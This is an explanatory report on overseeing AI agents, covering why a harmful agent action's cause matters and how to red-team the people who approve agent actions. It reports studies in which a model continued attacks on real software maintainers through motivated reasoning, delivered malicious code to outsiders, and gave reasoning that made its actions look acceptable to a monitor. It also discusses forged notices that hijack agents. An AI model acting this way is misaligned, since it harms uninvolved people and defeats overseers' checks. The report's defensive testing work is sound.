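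The cause of an action can also affect what the agent does after it is blocked. Claude Code's approver returns the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach. An overeager agent may well follow that instruction. A hijacked agent still has the attacker's instructions in its context and may try again, as may a misaligned one. Anthropic limits repeated refusals partly for this reason, so the cause matters a little even in a system designed to ignore it.

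### Investigation, repair and frequency

The cause matters more when someone has to explain an incident. The July attack is hard to place among Anthropic's four causes. Nobody had planted instructions, and AISI thinks the model acted to complete its task, which sounds like overeagerness, but few people would describe inventing colleagues that way. Mythos 5 had also described the maintainers as simulated characters, so it could have made an honest mistake about who was real.

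Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the task just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced internet access with simulated responses. They then added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

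Yet once its notes contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when the researchers asked it directly, saying that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its bad arguments about whether the maintainer was real were all arguments that the maintainer was fake. For instance, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a planted character, although many programmers use them. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in motivated reasoning, accepting whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They call their evidence for the underlying cause indirect, because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

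An approver who wants to know why an agent did something can't just ask it. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The wording of the question matters, because only three of them showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked whether the maintainer was real.

Reading the agent's reasoning has limits too. In a similar incident during one of Anthropic's own tests, its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. This supports Anthropic's choice to hide the agent's explanations from Claude Code's approver. But Anthropic considers checks on actions and reasoning complementary, since a model's reasoning may reveal a harmful intention even when its actions look harmless.

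After a fraudulent bank change, the accounts department would first check whether anything in the mailbox could have caused it. It can do this only if it has kept everything the agent read. If it finds a forged notice, it can warn the real supplier and other firms that may have received the same notice. If it finds nothing, it should warn the developer, because other customers are using the same model.

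The repairs also differ. A firm can fix a hijacked agent by deleting the planted text and clearing the agent's memory, and it can guard against forged notices by calling the supplier before every change. When the model itself is the cause, the developer has to change the model's training or the firm has to switch models. The developer may not know what to change. After the incidents in its own tests, Anthropic searched its training and found no single root cause.

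Correcting the model's information can help if it happens early enough. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time from early points in the run. That fell to 13% when researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that something like momentum sets in, which would be another reason to put the approval step before the first risky action.

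How often a firm should expect an attack also depends on whether it originates with the model or with a third party. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in at most 1% of runs, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

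These rates don't predict how the models would behave in ordinary office work, because the researchers designed the scenarios to resemble the July incident, and each began after earlier attempts had failed. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment, which could explain part of their better behaviour. In a different setting, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by any of four models.

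Still, the spread from 60% to zero suggests that a firm can greatly change its exposure to this kind of misbehaviour by switching models, and that a single update could change it for every customer at once. The number of forged notices depends on thieves. It would stay the same even if the firm used a perfectly loyal model, and would probably rise if thieves heard that the notices worked.

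## How to red-team the people who oversee an AI system

A control evaluation that assumes the reviewer is always right can't measure how often a firm's finance manager is wrong. The firm needs red teaming to measure that, and Ditz and colleagues recommend doing it continuously because new weaknesses keep emerging after a firm writes its first threat model. Testing people is more delicate than testing software because people behave differently once they expect a test, and some will resent their employer for deceiving them.

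### What the exercise should test

The exercise should test the approver, the approval prompt, the procedure and the workload together. If a finance manager accepts a forged change of bank details late on a Friday, the causes may include carelessness, a prompt that left out the sender's address, or rules that let the manager skip the confirmation call. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a better prompt more than halved the share of harmful requests that people approved. A firm that blames every bad result on the manager will probably respond with more training, which trials of phishing training suggest achieves little.

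A miss rate therefore applies only to the arrangement in which it was measured. If the firm updates the agent, redesigns the prompt or doubles the number of requests, it needs a new measurement. The firm can also change one part at a time to see how that part affects the miss rate. For example, half of the approvers could get a prompt that shows where the new account number came from, while the other half keep the old prompt.

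### Preparing and running the exercise

Someone senior to the approver and outside the accounts department should authorise the exercise in writing. They need to decide which people and kinds of request it covers, when it ends and who can stop it early. A few people in the security team should hold the list of planted requests, so that nobody dismisses a real attack as part of the exercise.

The testers then build a copy of the workflow, with the same agent, prompt and procedure but no connection to real money. The HAT-Lab platform is one model for this. The copy has to be safe even when the manager responds correctly to an attack. A manager who suspects a forgery will phone the supplier, so the suppliers in the copy should be fictional, with testers answering their phones. The copied agent should also have no way to send messages outside the test, since the agents in AISI's July 2026 test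 reached real, uninvolved people.

In a copy of the system, the manager knows that nothing is at stake and doesn't have the rest of the day's work to do. Once the procedure has proved safe there, the firm can plant test requests in the live queue. Each must carry a mark that the payment software can detect but neither the agent nor the manager can see, and the software must block the request even if the manager approves it.

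Testers can plant a false notice in the agent's mailbox or put a finished approval prompt straight into the manager's queue. The mailbox route tests the agent and the manager together, but it is slow if the agent stops most attempts. If one attempt in 35 gets past the agent and the manager approves 40% of those, only about 1.1% succeed overall, and the testers would need thousands of notices to learn much about the manager. Putting prompts straight into the queue is quicker, but it tests the manager separately. Multiplying the manager's failure rate by the agent's could underestimate the danger, because the attacks that fool an agent may also be the ones most likely to fool a person.

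Two people should agree beforehand on the correct answer to every planted request. They should also confirm that an approver who followed the procedure could have found that answer, because otherwise the result depends on luck. The requests should also vary in difficulty. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, used a scale from the US standards agency NIST that grades a simulated phishing e-mail by how many visible clues it contains and how closely its subject matches the recipient's normal work. Two security staff graded each e-mail separately, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy e-mails and 15.0% of the hard ones. A firm that planted only easy requests could therefore get a reassuring result without having improved anything.

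Some of the planted requests should be legitimate but odd-looking, such as a real change of bank that a supplier announces clumsily and at short notice. These test whether the manager can tell unusual requests from bad ones.

Planted requests should be rare and arrive at unpredictable times during ordinary work. They should also differ from one another, because colleagues talk. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a year-long phishing exercise with more than 13,000 e-mails. The researchers divided employees at random into 30 groups so that people in the same department were less likely to warn each other. They ran the first round before any training, to get a baseline, and never sent anyone the same e-mail twice.

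A comparison group does the same work without any attacks, which shows how many legitimate requests people normally refuse and how long they take to review each one. A third group could receive ordinary agent mistakes that are about as hard to spot as the attacks. Without that group, a firm can't tell whether its approvers are vulnerable to deception in particular or check poorly in general. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 40% and 60%, the testers would need roughly 100 bad requests in each of the two groups being compared, and more if each approver receives several.

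Afterwards, the testers tell the approvers what was planted and ask them what they saw, what they checked and why they decided as they did. The testers then remove every planted item from the mailbox, the agent's memory and the supplier records. The firm fixes whatever failed and repeats the exercise with new requests, because the approvers would recognise the old ones.

### What to measure

The miss rate on its own is easy to misread, so testers should record several measures for each group.

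| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | Bad requests accepted, divided by all bad requests planted |
| False refusal rate | Legitimate requests refused, divided by all legitimate requests |
| Time to decide | Median time between the prompt and the answer, with bad and legitimate requests kept apart |
| Escalation | Share of requests that the approver passes to someone else or checks with an outside source |
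| Confidence against accuracy | Share of correct answers at each level of confidence |
| Recovery | Time between a wrong approval and the moment someone stops or reverses the action |

An approver who refuses everything has a miss rate of zero, and so does one who passes every request to a colleague. Measuring the false refusal and escalation rates reveals both problems. At 200 requests a day, a false refusal rate of 10% means about 20 legitimate requests refused daily, and a firm facing that many refusals will soon tell its manager to be less careful. *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a 2019 field experiment on phishing in a government ministry, raises a similar concern, that urging staff to report suspicious e-mails may lead them to report many genuine ones. The ministry considered false reports much less harmful than a successful attack, but it had not measured how many there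 were.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the two error rates into a measure of how well someone can tell bad requests from good ones. Its symbol is *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(1 − miss rate) − *z*(false refusal rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An approver who refuses half of all requests at random has a miss rate and a false refusal rate of 50%, and a *d′* of zero. One who refuses a tenth at random has a miss rate of 90%, but *d′* is still zero. The approver's willingness to refuse is a separate quantity, called the criterion. Showing approvers better evidence on the screen should raise *d′*, while telling them to be careful may only move the criterion.

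Timing and logs help explain why an approver missed a bad request. The miss rate depends on how often approvers read requests and how often they spot a bad one when they do. If the software records whether the manager opened the supplier's letter before deciding, testers can estimate these two rates separately and choose a remedy based on them.

Confidence matters because approvers are more likely to phone to check a request when they feel unsure. Testers can ask them to rate their confidence after a random sample of decisions, since asking every time would make them more reflective than usual. To measure recovery, testers let the exercise continue after a wrong approval. In the copy, the fictional supplier could phone a week later to ask where its money is, and the testers would time how long the firm takes to freeze the new account.

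Dykstra proposes two further measures, which test the records and software around the approver. One, evidence linkage, is whether someone can trace each claim behind an action to evidence they can inspect, the claim's assumptions and a responsible person. Suppose the approval prompt for a change of bank details contains four claims: the supplier sent a letter, the old account has closed, the manager phoned the supplier and an invoice is due. If only the letter and the invoice are on file, only the first and last claims have supporting evidence.

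Invalidation latency is how long a system takes to detect that something it relied on is no longer true. Dykstra suggests that auditors deliberately change something the system relies on, for example by altering a tool's permissions or removing some monitoring data, and check whether the system identifies the affected claims and reduces the agent's authority. At the accounts department, an auditor could withdraw the record of the supplier's confirmation on a Monday. If the software kept treating the new account as confirmed until Thursday, the latency would be three days.

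Both measures suit the threat from outsiders, because a thief benefits when a false belief stays in the records after someone has discovered the truth. But Dykstra reports no test results and acknowledges that such measures are hard to put into practice. Someone has to decide what counts as one claim, and an agent that makes vaguer claims could score better because there is less to trace.

### How many planted requests are enough

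Suppose the manager refuses all 60 bad requests in an exercise. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is *p* and each decision is independent, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest true rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A manager who catches all 60 planted requests could therefore still miss about one bad request in 20. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of planted requests gives nearly the same rate.

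If one request in a hundred is planted, the manager has to answer 6,000 requests to receive 60 bad ones. At 200 requests a day, that takes 30 working days. The table gives the time for other results at the same rate.

| Bad requests planted | Misses | Highest true miss rate at 95% confidence | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 30 |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% | 30 |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% | 150 |

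The requests that matter most take the longest to test. The manager in the earlier example gets about six changes of bank details a day. If one in a hundred were planted, reaching 60 planted requests would take 1,000 working days, or about four years, and the firm would have changed its agent several times by then.

Ten managers could share the 60 requests and finish sooner, but the result would be an average across them. If one manager accepted everything and the other nine were perfect, the team would miss 10%, and an attacker who wrote to all ten would still get paid. Decisions by the same person also tend to be similar, so splitting the requests this way provides less information than the formula assumes.

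The other shortcut is to plant bad requests more often. If one request in five were planted, the manager would receive 60 of them in a day and a half, but the measured miss rate would probably be lower than the real one.

### Why frequent attacks are easier to catch

People tend to miss things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the best-known demonstration, in which Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

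Making targets rare mostly changes how willing people are to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded more evidence before reporting a rare target, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change measurably. Small studies reported the most extreme shifts, so the true effect may be smaller. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

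Suppose a firm tests an approver in an exercise where half the requests are bad. The approver misses 7% of the bad requests and refuses 10% of the legitimate ones, which gives a *d′* of about 2.8. Suppose bad requests then become rare, and the approver becomes more reluctant to refuse but can still tell bad requests from legitimate ones equally well. When their false refusal rate has fallen to about 1.3%, their miss rate will have risen to 30%. Based on the exercise, the firm would expect the approver to miss one bad request in 14, but they would miss almost one in three.

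People doing other kinds of work also miss more targets when targets are rarer. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people missed 13% of targets when targets were common and 29% when they appeared half the time, with no clear difference between forensic trainees and novices. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same effect among people who label data. Combining several people's answers usually reduced the errors. But in one study, where targets made up 10% of the items, individuals missed more than half of them, so adding more people's answers didn't lower the miss rate. A firm that let a majority of approvers decide could have the same problem.

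The effect may be weaker for approvers, because judging a letter about a bank account is quite different from looking for a shape on a screen. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and approvers seldom learn this. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen the rare category to include more things. An approver who sees few bad requests might likewise start to treat slightly odd ones as suspicious. Nobody seems to have measured which tendency is stronger when people approve an agent's actions, so a firm should assume that approvers miss more bad requests when those requests are rare, until its own data show otherwise.

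Planting requests also changes how the approver behaves. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of the displays. In some blocks they added 50 extra displays that always contained a target, and told the student afterwards where it was. Students found more of the ordinary targets in these blocks, and false alarms hardly increased. In the experiment that tracked eye movements, the detection rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to students believing targets were more common than they were.

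The improvement covered only the kinds of target the researchers had planted. In a second experiment, students looked for two letters. When every extra display contained the same one, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. If a firm plants only forged bank letters, its manager may become good at spotting those but no better at noticing that a file contains data it shouldn't.

If real attacks make up one in ten thousand requests, an exercise that plants one in a hundred will probably overstate how well the approver catches them. Testers could run the exercise at two rates, such as one in 20 and one in 100, to see how quickly the miss rate climbs as attacks become rarer. Estimating the miss rate for much rarer attacks would take a lot of guesswork, since Caruso and colleagues found few studies with targets in fewer than 1% of trials. Testers should also wait until the exercise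 is over before revealing which requests they planted. If the firm also wants the protective effect of planted requests, it can keep planting them permanently, but the measured miss rate will apply only while it does so.

### False threats in airport baggage

For years, airports have used a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button if they suspect something, and the system immediately shows whether it had added an image. If it had, they check the bag again without the added image.

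*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these false threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added an image to 2.9% of bags. The paper compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who were better at finding the projected images also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

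Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images, so the image scores overstated their performance. Earlier research at another airport had found that screeners considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Performance on the images also improved over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. Planted approval requests could likewise be unrealistic and become recognisable. A firm can reasonably use them to compare two prompts or to check whether reviewers' performance is getting worse, but it should treat the miss rate as a lower estimate of the true rate.

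The airport data also show that ranking individuals takes many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. Rough comparisons between groups commonly require a reliability of at least 0.7, and scores that affect someone's job require at least 0.8. Screeners needed an average of 125 false threats each to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. At two planted requests a day, a finance manager would take 107 working days to receive 214. Approvers could need a different number, depending on how much they differ from one another and how hard the requests are.

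The comparison with airports fails in important ways. A gun is prohibited in anyone's bag, but a change of bank details can look the same whether the supplier or a thief requested it. Testers therefore have to invent a supporting history for each planted request, which is far more work than adding a picture. Screeners also do nothing but look for threats, usually for about 20 minutes before they rotate to another position, whereas the finance manager has other work and wants the invoice paid. The airport system also didn't measure false alarms properly, because screeners stop many bags for harmless reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid.

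Planting threats is not always the best use of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases among the scans did not improve detection compared with having two people examine each scan. A firm might likewise gain more from having a second person independently check large payments than from permanently planting test requests.

### Simulated phishing

Many firms already send their staff fake phishing e-mails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. These exercises are closer to the finance manager's situation, since they take place during ordinary work and the danger comes from an outsider's message.

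Two large studies found little or no benefit from anti-phishing lessons. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the lessons did not make people more resistant and may have made them more susceptible. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reported an eight-month randomised trial with 19,789 employees of a large healthcare provider. Employees who got lessons clicked on phishing links only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who didn't. Employees closed more than half of the lessons within ten seconds.

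Rozema and Davis found no significant effect of phishing training among 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm. Their untrained group had only 462 people, so they could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Ho and colleagues found. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) attributes any benefit to the regular reminder that phishing exists, since few employees read the lesson. An exercise for approvers should therefore aim to find faults in the prompt and the procedure, with improving the approvers a secondary goal at best.

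In the trial by Ho and colleagues, the choice of message affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. A firm that sent the holiday message in January and the password message in December could have concluded that its training had prevented nearly all failures. Sending the same messages to a group without the training protects against this mistake. Testers who compare two approval prompts similarly need to show both groups the same requests.

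Phishing exercises also show that a single round can be misleading. In the first month, 9.7% of the employees clicked, but after eight months 56% had clicked at least once. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 192,840 simulated e-mails to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not clicked. This could mean that clicking becomes a habit or just that some people are easier to fool. Either way, a firm that planted one request per manager would learn little about how those managers would respond to a thief who kept trying.

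The most encouraging results from phishing exercises are about groups. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports exposed new phishing campaigns quickly and that employees kept reporting over the long term. Rozema and Davis compared groups of employees who had received the same message, and in 36% to 55% of cases someone reported it before anyone clicked. A firm with several approvers could measure whether they protect each other in the same way by planting similar requests in several queues and recording whether the first refusal leads to a warning for the other approvers.

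An approver differs from the recipient of a phishing e-mail in ways that affect the measurements. Employees can ignore an e-mail, and in the university data most neither clicked nor reported, so a low click rate may partly mean that people never opened the message. An approver has to answer, so the miss rate is easier to interpret. A click is also a less serious failure than an approval, because someone who clicks out of curiosity may still refuse to type in a password, while a manager who accepts a request has completed the action. Because the approval prompt comes from a familiar assistant, a firm can't assume that staff who do well against phishing will do well as approvers.

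### Testing staff fairly

An employer that tests its approvers this way deceives people who have little power to object. In the study by Ho and colleagues, employees knew that the healthcare provider ran phishing simulations but not when, and it assured them that the results would not affect their employment. Its security, legal and research compliance teams approved the work, and the outside researchers saw only anonymous data. The only debriefing was the lesson shown to employees who clicked.

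A general announcement of this kind is a reasonable minimum for consent. It may make people a little more careful, but airport screeners also know they are being tested, and their results still predict how they do in covert tests. Approvers deserve a fuller debriefing than the healthcare employees got, because judgement is central to their job and they may have spent an hour agonising over a fake request. Debriefing everyone also avoids singling out those who made mistakes.

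The most effective deceptions are often the least fair. The holiday message worked so well because people care about their time off, and a real thief would readily use such a subject. Testers can still leave out threats to the approver's job and invented personal tragedies without losing much, because calm, factual prose persuaded people about as well as manipulative language in experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. A firm that wants to know how its managers respond to emotional pressure can ask for volunteers and tell them roughly what to expect.

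Punishing people who miss a planted request would be unfair and would spoil the measurement. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold. But screeners see hundreds of false threats a year, whereas a manager who has missed two out of ten may have been unlucky. Managers who fear for their jobs would also refuse more legitimate requests and hide real mistakes, which would slow the recovery after an actual fraud. Scoring managers without also assessing the prompt would make them what Dykstra calls a "liability sink", a person who carries the blame for a system they had no real means of understanding or controlling.

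Privacy is harder to protect in a small firm. Ho and colleagues could hide each person among thousands, but if a firm has only one finance manager, every result identifies that person. An outside tester could keep the individual records and tell the firm only what needs fixing. The logs should cover only the approval task, not how fast the manager works in general, and the firm should delete them once it has fixed the problems.

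Exercises can also weaken people's response to real attacks. Managers who have received five planted requests may assume that a sixth suspicious request is also a test and refuse it without telling anyone, leaving the thief free to try a colleague. Similarly, airport screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it added no test image. Testers should therefore never send a false alert through the firm's channel for real fraud warnings. When a manager reports a request, the security team should treat it as real until it has checked the list of planted ones. Managers should get the same thanks for reporting a planted request as for reporting a real one.

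### What anyone has published so far

As of early December 2026, no AI developer or public body appears to have published an exercise in which testers posed as outsiders and tried to deceive working approvers through an AI agent. The closest is Anthropic's August 2026 study with planted commands, but its testers had nothing of their own to protect, and the danger was meant to be obvious, whereas a real attacker would make the request look routine. Anthropic also published no false refusal rate for the same people, so readers can't calculate how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones.

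Academic research has gaps in the same area. Kodathala and colleagues have not yet tested their approval prompts on people. In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues wrote that no earlier study had examined how software developers decide whether to approve individual permission requests from coding agents.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had doctors review them. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they overlooked missing information about as often as false statements. Like the finance manager, they were professionals checking an AI system's work in their own field, although no outsider was trying to deceive them.

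Some firms may have tested their approvers privately. They would have good reason not to publish the results, since thieves could use the miss rates to choose which finance departments to target.
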